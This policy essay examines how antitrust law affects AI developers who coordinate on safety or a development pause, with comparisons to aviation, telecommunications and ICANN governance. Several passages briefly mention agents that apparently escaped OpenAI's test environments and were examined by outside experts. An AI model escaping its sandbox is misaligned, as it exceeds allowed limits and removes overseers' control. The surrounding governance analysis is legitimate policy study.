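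Felstead makes the best case that competition law deters AI developers from cooperating on safety. He argues that a company's lawyer has to consider years of litigation, triple damages, class actions, and state attorneys general who can sue even if the federal government approves. Those risks are enough to make a cautious lawyer advise against an agreement that a judge might eventually have allowed.

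American guidance has also been limited. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026 and were still working on them in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked antitrust experts what to include. According to aicentral, one research group proposed a safe zone for joint research by firms with less than 25% of the market. That would not help the largest developers if the UN's scientific panel is right that three firms supply over 60% of the models other companies use online.

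Several current and former officials reply that the law already allows enough cooperation on safety. Jonathan Kanter, who signed the transatlantic statement of July 2024 for the Justice Department, said that genuine safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who runs the department's antitrust division, invited the laboratories to bring him their concerns. In mid-September he said that no one had requested such a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He was also considering updating the cybersecurity guidance to cover AI.

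AI developers already have some options. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter telling a company in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. Joint research ventures that notify the antitrust agencies can limit their liability to actual rather than triple damages. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, says in a summary of his *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room to cooperate than the debate over a waiver suggests. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, apparently agreed in September, when he said the company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

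But those talks were reportedly about safety work, not slowing down. Kanter's remark also concerned legitimate collaboration on safety and security, and the 2014 statement was about technical threats. The officials and Felstead disagree less than they seem to, because the officials are mostly thinking of incident reports and tests, while he is writing about a pause. He is probably right about a pause, and a favorable letter from the Justice Department would not settle the matter, since it would not bind private plaintiffs. Someone has already sued over alleged coordination among leading developers to slow AI, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

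Even a pause might be legal under one theory. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run, and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints would protect an agreement to pause. Under this doctrine, courts tolerate restrictions that are reasonably necessary for a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have made this defense harder by talking about slowing down, when they could have announced joint safety protocols and let slower releases follow. His advice is sensible, but a court would still ask whether the delay was necessary for the protocols.

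### Would an exemption protect the incumbents?

Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that by early October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with such an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". A moat is whatever keeps rivals out of a profitable market. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among lawmakers and smaller technology companies.

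The economist George Stigler made the classic case for this suspicion in 1971, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*. An industry has much to gain from the rules that govern it, while each customer has only a little to lose, so the industry works harder to influence the rules. Stigler concluded that industries usually acquire regulation and have it run for their benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, makes a similar argument about Amodei's plan, saying that only companies that can afford large legal teams would shape the rules.

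The cost of evaluations can also keep newcomers out. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If a law required every developer to spend even a tenth as much, each would pay $20 million a year, which could put many start-ups out of business.

The big companies also own parts of one another. Microsoft has about 27% of OpenAI, and Alphabet has a stake in Anthropic, which competes with Alphabet's own DeepMind. A company with stakes in two rivals loses less than others do when those rivals stop competing. This is a reason not to let the companies decide for themselves when a pause should begin and end, though it doesn't show that their concern about safety is insincere.

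But a pause could hurt the incumbents. The best open-weight models are only about half a year behind in cyber capabilities, so if A, B and C stopped for six months and the makers of open models did not, most of that lead would disappear, along with much of the safety benefit. Limits on the most advanced capabilities therefore tend to help followers, while the leaders tend to benefit from expensive tests that every developer must run. Critics of "pacing" often treat these limits and tests as one policy.

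An exemption could name the dangerous capability, expire after a fixed period, and take effect only when a public body has found that the danger is real. Felstead thinks the law is an obstacle, but he also opposes a general exemption for AI companies and wants conditions that stop a narrow one from becoming cover for collusion. The question was still open on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law was enough or the agencies should issue clearer guidance.

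### Limits that governments order

The simplest legal solution is for a government to order the delay, because a company that obeys a binding law is not conspiring with anyone. American competitors are allowed to lobby together for such a law, so A, B and C could jointly ask Congress to impose the six-month delay that they are not allowed to agree on among themselves.

Amodei moved in this direction in a second essay on 30 November. He asked Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, before a new frontier model could help build the next one. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by Thezvi, quotes him as wanting companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation.

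The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would turn parts of the developers' cooperation into legal duties. Developers would have to report safety incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In November, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the bill to add audits of recursive self-improvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). None of these federal proposals was law by late November.

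Governments can also act badly. The June order against Anthropic's two strongest models limited supply, and no company could be sued for agreeing to it. But the Commerce Department rescinded it by the end of the month, after lawmakers demanded to know its legal basis and a legal technology firm sued. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) adds that the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next models to vetted partners. An order removes the antitrust risk for the company that obeys, but it can send customers to a rival, so a government should consult its competition authority before issuing one.

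A voluntary arrangement does not give the same protection. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Tam's *United States* counts it among the administration's voluntary safeguards. Promises like these don't limit output, and an antitrust court is unlikely to object to them.

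But if the signatories later used the accord to agree on their pace, the president's signature would not excuse them. American oil companies tried a similar defence after they propped up petrol prices with the knowledge of federal officials. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that the companies had no immunity even if officials had "winked at" the scheme or "tacitly approved" it. Congress can grant immunity, as it once did for airline fare conferences by letting a regulator approve them.

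The Federal Trade Commission has meanwhile taken up safety directly. One of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. The commission enforces antitrust law and also a ban on unfair or deceptive practices, which can cover safety. If a developer told customers that it always tested agents in a sealed environment, but knew that the environment was not fully sealed, the statement could be deceptive whatever the developer's market share. The investigation could also give the commissioners better evidence of how serious the incidents were when they judge a request for an antitrust exemption.

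### Permission stops at the border

A US exemption would not bind other jurisdictions. In 1984 the European Commission fined foreign producers of wood pulp for coordinating their prices in Europe. Some were American and belonged to an export association that was exempt from US antitrust law. The European Court of Justice held in 1988 that European competition law still applied, because US law allowed the association but did not require it, so its members could have obeyed both laws. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 1993 about London reinsurers whose conduct was lawful in Britain.

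A, B and C would therefore need the delay to be acceptable in every large market where they sell. A binding American order would be a stronger defence than an exemption, but they would still have to show that the order left them no choice about their conduct in Europe.

The G7 competition authorities are probably the best forum for incident reports and common tests. They enforce the law in most of the markets that matter to the leading American developers, and in Rome they promised to scrutinise companies' claims about security. They could publish a joint statement describing the exchanges and tests that none of them intends to challenge, so that developers could use the same design everywhere. The OECD could extend the statement to more countries as a recommendation. Each authority would remain free to change its mind, and the statement would be of little use if the American agencies stayed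 away, as they seem to have done in Ottawa.

Competition authorities can't decide how long a pause should last, because they can't judge how dangerous a model is. They also can't assure American developers that Chinese developers will stop too, which is what the Americans would most want. Only the governments of the countries with frontier developers can give that assurance. Even an agreement between companies would raise legal questions in China, whose Anti-Monopoly Law generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology.

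The United States and China agreed to talk about AI after President Trump met President Xi. On 25 September, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. Reuters reported that China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The incident channel is the governmental equivalent of the reports that developers share with each other, and it falls far short of a shared limit on the pace of AI development.

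A speed limit would need verification, which *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express regards as the weak point of Amodei's plan. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. From outside, a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. OpenAI has published figures on how well its successive models predict text and suggested using this as a measure of pace, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. An inspector would still need access to the company to check the figures. The figures would also show rivals how fast each developer is advancing, so an antitrust lawyer would want to see how the companies used them.

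The same newspaper article describes a mathematical model of the race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to catch up. According to the model, the sprint ends when the country behind comes to fear a catastrophe more, and cutting its chip supply does not have that effect. If that is right, incident reports are more valuable than they look, because a Chinese developer that learns how OpenAI's agents got out has a reason to check its own test environments, and perhaps to slow down. This would not require an agreement that a competition authority has to approve.

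## How aviation, telecommunications and internet names divide the same work

Governments have already had to keep other international industries working safely while deciding who may compete in them. In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards, and separate treaties settle which airlines may fly where. In telecommunications, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) handles technical matters, while governments wrote competition rules into a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement. For internet names, a private organisation, ICANN, covers both subjects in its bylaws and refers competition questions to governments.

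| Field | Safety or technical order | Competition | What a country or company can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | ICAO and national aviation authorities | Bilateral treaties and national authorities | Permission to fly to another country |
| Telecommunications | ITU | National regulators, under WTO rules | Trade benefits |
| Internet names | ICANN and its technical panel | The authority to which ICANN refers a case | ICANN's approval or its contract |

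These arrangements depend on conditions that AI only partly meets. Officials have to know who the operators are and agree on technical standards. Someone must be able to withhold a licence, a contract or access to a market, and states have to accept binding rules.

### Aviation: one treaty for safety, thousands for routes

Delegates from 52 countries met in Chicago in November 1944 to plan civil aviation after the war. In the preamble to their treaty, reproduced in UNHCR's *Chicago Convention on International Civil Aviation*, they said they wanted aviation to develop "in a safe and orderly manner" and air services to rest on "equality of opportunity". They created a detailed system for regulating safety but could not agree on which countries' airlines could carry passengers on international routes.

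The United States, which had most of the world's transport aircraft, wanted airlines to decide how often to fly. The British wanted an international authority to share out flights and control fares, because they had few suitable planes. The conference produced a side agreement that lets airlines fly over another country or land there to refuel, and a broader one on carrying passengers. Few states joined the broader agreement, and the United States left it in 1946. Scheduled airlines therefore need permission from every country they serve, under Article 6 of the main treaty. Governments now trade these permissions in thousands of bilateral treaties.

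ICAO's Council, a group of elected member states, adopts the safety standards. A state that cannot meet a standard must notify ICAO of the difference, under the article titled "Departures from international standards and procedures" (FCDO, 1953). When a state does meet the minimum standards, other states must in return recognise its pilots' licences and airworthiness certificates.

ICAO cannot ground an airline, so it relies on other governments to act on its audits. Since 1999 its auditors have checked whether each country has the laws, inspectors and licensing procedures to supervise its airlines. In early 2015 they found that Thailand had licensed airlines without adequate checks. Japan and South Korea refused new flights by Thai airlines that March, ICAO published a formal warning in June, and the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating in December. Thailand set up a new aviation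 authority and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO withdrew the warning in October 2017.

Other countries could put this pressure on Thailand because its airlines needed their permission to land. Many bilateral treaties now let a government refuse another country's airlines if that country does not apply ICAO's standards. The treaties on market access therefore help enforce safety rules that a different body writes.

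ICAO's aims go beyond safety. Under Article 44 of the Convention, it should give every state a fair opportunity to operate international airlines, meet people's need for economical air transport, and "prevent economic waste caused by unreasonable competition". A modern competition authority would be unlikely to use that last phrase, but the drafters were probably thinking of subsidised airlines flying half-empty planes on the same routes.

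ICAO's mandate also covers economic matters, but its members gave it no power over routes or fares, so it mostly advises on them and lacks the real influence it has on safety. For example, the website that hosts ICAO's *Proceedings of the International Civil Aviation Conference* also offers a compendium of national competition policies.

### Airlines that agreed their own fares

Governments still had to decide who would set fares. In February 1946, the American and British governments settled their differences in Bermuda. They specified the routes, left airlines fairly free to choose how many flights to run, and let the International Air Transport Association (IATA) set fares, subject to both governments' approval. Other countries copied the arrangement.

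Airlines founded IATA, a private body, in 1945. An aviation law published by the Australian Government (1960) defines it as an association incorporated by the Canadian parliament, whereas ICAO gets its status from the Chicago Convention. IATA's members met in regional conferences and had to agree on each fare unanimously before sending it to governments. American antitrust law normally forbids rivals to set prices together, but the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator, approved the conferences, which gave them immunity under the law of the time.

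The unanimity rule favoured airlines with high costs. If three airlines needed $250, $300 and $350 a seat to cover their costs, the third could veto any fare below $350. Passengers on the other two would then pay higher fares because the third was inefficient.

The airlines also had to police one another, since a member that cannot cut its fares can still attract passengers with better service. In 1958 Pan American complained that European airlines were serving elaborate open sandwiches to economy passengers, who were supposed to get plain ones, and IATA fined Scandinavian Airlines.

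Airlines outside the agreement gradually weakened it. The Icelandic airline Loftleiðir, which did not belong to IATA, sold cheap transatlantic tickets with a stop in Reykjavik. Charter companies also got round the agreed fares. In 1978, as Congress was deregulating domestic fares, the Civil Aeronautics Board asked the airlines to show why it should not withdraw its approval of the fare conferences. The airlines and several foreign governments objected, and the conferences survived in a looser form for almost thirty years. In 2007 the American government withdrew antitrust immunity for conferences on routes to Europe, and the European Commission's exemption for the same routes ended.

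The immunity lasted 61 years, although it began as a way out of a diplomatic deadlock. That is a good reason to give any antitrust exemption for AI developers an expiry date. In AI, the likely counterpart to the airline Loftleiðir is a developer that stays outside an agreed slowdown.

The fatal accident rate of American airlines kept falling after Congress deregulated fares and tickets became cheaper. But the economist Nancy Rose found in 1990 that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, and the link was strongest among smaller ones. Both findings make sense if inspectors hold every airline to a minimum safety standard and richer airlines spend more than it requires. Price competition among AI developers is riskier because they have no comparable standard to meet.

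### What aviation offers AI

Proposals for an international AI body often use ICAO as a starting point. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a plan by Robert Trager and others for an International AI Organisation that would develop standards and monitor compliance. The organisation could be part of the UN or independent.

In their original 2023 paper, Trager and his colleagues wanted this organisation to certify countries, much as ICAO audits governments and leaves them to regulate airlines. Members would ban imports of goods that use AI from an uncertified country and could stop selling it specialised chips. If a country let its developers train dangerous models without supervision, and its car makers used those models in their vehicles, the car makers would lose their export markets and have good reason to lobby their government for stricter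 rules.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) takes a similar approach but puts more emphasis on helping countries. It notes that future rules may limit access to powerful AI in places that govern it badly. An international organisation could then help more countries meet the standards and get access.

The first condition, identifiable operators, holds for the leading developers. There are few of them, and each has a home country that could supervise it, as Thailand supervises Thai airlines. Open models are different because thousands of people can run copies of a published model without telling anyone, whereas an aircraft has a registration number and one operator at a time.

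Technical standards for AI are further behind. Aviation authorities learned what to require from decades of crash investigations, whose sole aim under ICAO's rules is to prevent future accidents. There have been fewer investigations of AI incidents, although some outside experts examined OpenAI's escaped agents. The safety institutes' first joint guidance covers how to run tests, but the institutes have not agreed on what results would show that a model is safe enough.

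Aviation's sanction is the part of its system that transfers least well to AI. An aircraft has to land somewhere, so the destination country can turn it away. A government can likewise ban the sale of a foreign AI service, but the developer can still train the model at home, and some of the worst dangers may come from training. Dependence on other countries also affects states' willingness to join. In 1944 even the United States needed other countries' airports, whereas an American developer needs no foreign permit to train a model, though it does need chips from Taiwan.

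Trager's plan would also affect competition. A hospital choosing among five suppliers of diagnostic software would be left with three if two came from uncertified countries. That loss of choice may be justified. But the certifying countries may have software companies of their own, which would benefit from a standard that a foreign rival fails for reasons unrelated to safety. In aviation, bilateral treaties at least give a country whose airlines are excluded someone to negotiate with.

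### Telecommunications: competition rules in a trade agreement

The ITU was founded in 1865 to deal with telegrams. Its members now coordinate satellite orbits and divide up the radio spectrum, so that a taxi company's radio on one side of a border doesn't interfere with an ambulance's on the other. Their radio rules are a treaty that binds states. Most of the ITU's technical standards are voluntary, but a telephone maker that ignores them may end up with a product that doesn't work abroad.

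For most of the ITU's history, the telephone company in most countries was a state monopoly, so governments had little reason to discuss how it treated competitors. That changed when they began to let new companies into the market. A new company with 1,000 customers has nothing worth selling if those customers cannot call the old company's 10 million. The old company can refuse to connect the calls, or charge more for connecting them than the new company can afford.

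Governments dealt with this at the WTO. In February 1997, 69 of them concluded a deal on basic telecommunications. As Noam and Drake, in *The 1997 WTO Agreement on Telecommunications*, explain, it is no treaty of its own. It consists of market-opening promises in 55 national lists, which form part of the WTO's treaty on services. (There are fewer lists than governments because the European Commission negotiated for the EU's members.)

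According to the ITU, 63 of the 69 governments added a short set of regulatory principles, the Reference Paper, to their lists in whole or in part. Listing the principles made them binding, so another state could bring a case against a government that broke them. Tuthill (1997), a member of the WTO's staff, urged regulators to master the new rules because they were "legally binding and enforceable".

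The Reference Paper applies to a "major supplier", defined in the ITU's copy as a company that can materially affect prices and supply in a market because it controls essential facilities or because of how it uses its position. Essential facilities are those that others cannot feasibly replace, such as the only telephone lines into a town.

Governments have to maintain "appropriate measures" to stop major suppliers from engaging in anti-competitive practices. The European Commission's copy of the WTO's *General Agreement on Trade in Services* (2021) includes three examples of such practices:

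- using profits from one service to undercut rivals in another
- using information obtained from competitors against them
- withholding technical information that other companies need in time to offer their services

The state must also ensure that rivals can connect to the major supplier's network at rates based on cost, and that the regulator is independent of the companies it regulates. Companies cannot bring cases to the WTO, so a rival that gets no connection must persuade its own government to complain.

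### The Mexico ruling of 2004

The United States brought the test case against Mexico, where the former monopoly, Telmex, still carried most calls. Neven and Mavroidis note in *Mexico* that the WTO panel was the first to consider only the rules on services and the first to deal with the Reference Paper.

The dispute was about what American telephone companies paid to have their customers' calls completed in Mexico. Under Mexican rules, the company with the most outgoing calls, Telmex, negotiated one price with foreign companies, and every other Mexican company had to charge the same. Another rule divided incoming calls among the Mexican companies in proportion to their outgoing calls.

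These rules gave Telmex's rivals no reason to compete. Suppose the agreed price was 15 cents a minute and the cost was 5 cents. The rules barred a rival that could profit at 8 cents from offering that price. A lower price would have won it no extra calls anyway, because a company with a tenth of the outgoing calls got a tenth of the incoming ones whatever it charged.

In April 2004 the panel found for the United States on most points. It decided that Telmex was a major supplier and that its rates were well above cost. To interpret "cost", the panel drew partly on an ITU recommendation, so the trade body made use of the technical body's work. The panel also found that Mexico had failed to prevent anti-competitive practices, since its own rules required companies to fix a price and share the market. Mexico won on some services because it had never promised to open them.

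Mexico had argued that a company obeying the law could not be acting anti-competitively. The panel disagreed, because a government could otherwise escape its promises by ordering the practice it had promised to prevent. A binding government order to delay an AI model may protect developers from antitrust suits, but if states had an agreement like the Reference Paper for AI, the government that gave the order might have to justify it to other states.

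Mexico did not appeal and scrapped both rules that August. The ruling worked, but nearly four years had passed since the United States first complained.

### A Reference Paper for AI

Parts of the text would fit AI well. A chip maker that withholds technical information from a company writing competing software would be acting much like a telephone company that hides the details of its network. A cloud provider also learns how much computing power its customers use, including customers developing models that compete with its own.

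Deciding who counts as a major supplier would be harder. In most towns, nobody was going to lay a second set of telephone lines, but Nvidia is easier to do without than the local telephone network was, since Google and Amazon have designed their own chips, though at great expense. TSMC, which all three companies depend on, comes closer to controlling an essential facility. In cloud computing, a panel would have to decide whether any of the three large providers could affect the market on its own.

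Setting rates based on cost would also be difficult. An engineer can estimate what it costs to complete a one-minute call, but the cost of answering a question with a frontier model depends on how much of the research and training expense each answer should cover. That share changes whenever the developer releases a new model.

If a government loses a WTO case and ignores the ruling, the winner can withdraw trade benefits, usually by raising tariffs. But the WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear a case since December 2019, so a government that loses can block the ruling by appealing. The services treaty also has an exception for essential security interests. The United States already restricts advanced chips on security grounds, and it would very probably invoke the exception if another country complained about their supply.

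The biggest obstacle is getting states to agree. In 1997 nearly every government had a dominant telephone company at home and companies that wanted to expand abroad, so each gave something up and gained something. The dominant suppliers of AI are mostly American, so the United States would take on most of the duties in an AI version of that agreement and gain little from other countries' promises.

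Even in 1997 governments accepted competition rules only for telecommunications. In August 2004, two months after adopting the Mexico ruling, they dropped a proposal to negotiate general competition rules at the WTO. An agreement limited to cloud computing might therefore have a better chance than one covering the whole AI stack, especially if it benefited American companies, for example by ending rules that force customers to keep data in their own country.

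### Internet names: both subjects in one set of bylaws

When someone types a web address, their computer looks up the number of the machine it should contact. The search begins with the root zone, a central list of endings such as .com and .org. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California non-profit founded in 1998, coordinates that list. Companies called registries each run an ending, as Verisign does for .com, and registrars sell individual names to the public.

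ICANN's mission, under its *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023), is to keep the naming system stable and secure. It must also work through processes that "enable competition and open entry in Internet-related markets", and one of its core values is promoting competition in the registration of names. When two core values conflict, the result must serve a policy that the internet community has developed, or otherwise best serve the mission. Since the mission is stability, competition would probably lose a close case, though the bylaws do not explicitly rank the two.

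Under its bylaws, ICANN has no regulatory authority from any government. Its power comes from contracts. ICANN's *COM Registry Agreement* requires Verisign to follow the policies that ICANN's community adopts. In urgent cases, ICANN's Board can impose a temporary policy. The Board must reaffirm it every 90 days, and it lapses after a year unless the community adopts it. A registry that refused to comply could in principle lose its contract.

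A dispute with Verisign taught ICANN that it needed a procedure for new services. In September 2003 Verisign began sending everyone who mistyped a .com address to its search page, which carried advertising. Network engineers objected that spam filters and other software relied on the usual error message. Verisign stopped when ICANN demanded it, but sued ICANN a few months later, partly under antitrust law. The service raised both technical and competition questions, and nobody had agreed beforehand who should answer either.

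### How ICANN refers a case

The procedure that followed has deadlines for most steps. ICANN's *Contracted Parties* describes the version that applied until June 2019, when ICANN revised the details:

1. The registry describes the service and its likely effects on the network, on registrars and on competition. ICANN checks that the request is complete.
2. ICANN has 15 days to decide whether the service raises significant questions of security, stability or competition. It can consult outside experts in confidence.
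3. If it finds none, the registry can launch the service, unless its contract needs a material change. The Board has to consider such a change.
4. Questions of security or stability go to a technical panel, which has 45 days to report. The public can comment on the report, and the Board then has 30 days to decide.
5. Questions of competition go to a government competition authority. The registry has to hold the service back for 45 days after the referral, unless the authority clears it sooner.

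A service can go to the panel and the authority at the same time. According to ICANN's *Registry Services Technical Evaluation Panel*, the panel's chair picks at most five experts for each case, and none may have a financial, legal or competitive conflict of interest.

ICANN's lawyers do the first check for competition problems. As ICANN's *Registry Services Evaluation Process* explains, they consider whether a proposed registry service affects prices, which markets it might change, and whether it favours some customers or registrars. They often consult antitrust specialists. The lawyers only have to recognise a possible problem and refer it to a competition authority, which has the legal powers to decide whether the problem is real. They choose the authority based on where the registry and its customers are, so an American case would normally go to the Justice Department or the Federal Trade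 Commission, and a European one to the European Commission. If the customers are in many places, the case may go to several authorities.

In an early case in 2006, the registry for .travel proposed a search page much like Verisign's. The technical panel found a reasonable risk of harm to the network, and the Board rejected the proposal.

The competition route was tested in November 2017, when Verisign asked to auction the name o.com. Single-letter .com names are rare because the registry has kept most of them off the market. Verisign would receive only its standard fee of $7.85 a year, and the auction proceeds would go to non-profit organisations. But only Verisign could sell the name, and Murphy (2017), in *ICANN punts o.com auction to US watchdogs*, thought its "cash-printing, market dominance" put it in a sensitive political position.

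ICANN found no significant security problem, but thought the auction might raise competition issues. It wrote to the Justice Department on 7 December 2017. A week later Hoag (2017), the head of the department's technology and financial services section, replied without giving reasons that, after "careful consideration", the antitrust division did not intend to open an investigation.

ICANN took much longer, because the auction required a change to Verisign's contract. ICANN's *Approval of Amendment to Implement the Registry Service Request from Verisign* (2019) records 29 public comments. Two commenters worried about fraud, because the Latin letter "o" looks the same as a Greek letter and a Cyrillic letter, and similar-looking names already existed. ICANN judged the risk no greater than for single-letter names under other endings.

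Other commenters worried about the price. The winner would have to pay 5% of the bid each year for twenty years after the first five, so a bid of $10,000 would cost $20,000 in total. They feared that Verisign would later charge similar renewal fees for other names. The Board replied that Verisign could collect only the standard fee. It approved the auction on 14 March 2019, 15 months after the Justice Department's letter.

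The auction seems not to have led to a sale. *Did a sexy Russian spy nerf the o.com auction?* (Murphy, 2022) reported no sign of one more than three years later. The retailer Overstock, which had wanted o.com since at least 2004, then changed its own name to Bed Bath & Beyond. Domain Incite's *o.com auction likely a damp squib after Overstock rebrand* calls Overstock the most motivated bidder.

### Weaknesses of the referral

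The o.com case shows that a referral can be quick, but it was an easy case about one name. A difficult one could take an authority more than 45 days, and the registry does not have to wait longer than that unless the authority uses its own powers to stop the service. Rubens Kuhl, commenting under Murphy's article, called the procedure "a 45-day penalty, not a blocking evaluation". Most requests are not referred. ICANN's *RSEP Process*, a log of requests up to 2021, lists all 29 requests numbered in 2020 as approved, though a few still needed a contract change.

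The procedure also leaves out the industry's largest competition question, which is how much Verisign may charge for .com. ICANN could review new services, but the US Commerce Department controlled the .com price. Under a 2012 agreement, Verisign had to show the department that market conditions no longer justified the price limits before it could have them removed.

ICANN also cannot protect a company from antitrust law. Uniregistry, an applicant for several new domain endings, asked the Justice Department to approve private auctions between competing applicants. CRE's *DOJ Antitrust Division refuses to issue review letter* quotes the company's account, in which the department stressed that no private party, "including ICANN", could grant immunity. An AI standards body could not grant immunity either, though its approval might help persuade a court that a test was reasonable.

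ICANN's meetings may create antitrust problems because competing companies help write its policies. Domain Incite reports that one working group discussed capping what registries charge registrars for transferring names in bulk, and mentioned dollar amounts. Michael Palage, a critic of ICANN, warned its general counsel that this could break antitrust law, and suggested a written antitrust policy for such meetings. AI developers who meet to write a safety test would also need such a policy.

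### Combining the models for AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that many scholars reject the idea of copying any one of these bodies whole. Some expect a "regime complex", in which several institutions with overlapping tasks share the work. Others would combine parts of existing institutions, such as ICAO's standards, the climate panel's scientific assessments and the nuclear agency's inspections.

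*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) also argues that AI governance cannot simply reuse an old model, but it describes ICAO and the International Maritime Organization as useful precedents for common standards, liability and tracing the causes of accidents.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes Robinson's 2025 proposal for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, which the United States and China would have to start negotiating immediately to have a first version by 2028. But the paper also warns that AI develops faster than diplomacy and that the industry may capture any new regulator.

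The precedents in these works are mainly models for safety functions. Unfortunately, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* does not include ICANN among its examples. ICANN's referral procedure would suit a system of several bodies, because each could keep its own expertise while the procedure set out when they should consult one another and how quickly they should answer.

If three developers wanted to adopt a common safety test, they could send one proposal to a safety institute. Its experts would have 45 days to decide whether the test measures a real danger, while a competition authority would examine whether it shuts out smaller rivals in the same period. A government could begin with its own institute and authority without waiting for a treaty.

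ICANN's time limits are realistic even for AI. It allows 15 days for the first check, 45 for the panel and 30 for the Board, a total of 90 days excluding public comments. This matches the upper end of the 60 to 90 day waiting period that Amodei proposed for new frontier models. A safety review and a competition review of the same model could both take place in that time, so the competition review need not add any delay.

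AI has no equivalent of the root zone. ICANN's contract is valuable because a new domain ending does not work for most internet users unless it is on ICANN's list, but developers can publish an AI model without being on any central list. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests a partial substitute, in which a certificate would be suspended after sustained non-compliance and interoperability with "governed infrastructure" would be restricted. If that infrastructure included the large cloud platforms, suspension would hurt any developer that sells to businesses, though people could still run open models on their own machines.

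Large cloud providers, however, also sell AI models. A rule requiring them to refuse uncertified models would give them an acceptable reason to refuse competitors. A small developer that lost its certificate over a late form could lose most of its customers the same day, and some of those customers would probably switch to a model owned by the cloud provider that had cut it off. A competition authority should therefore review such a rule before it takes effect.
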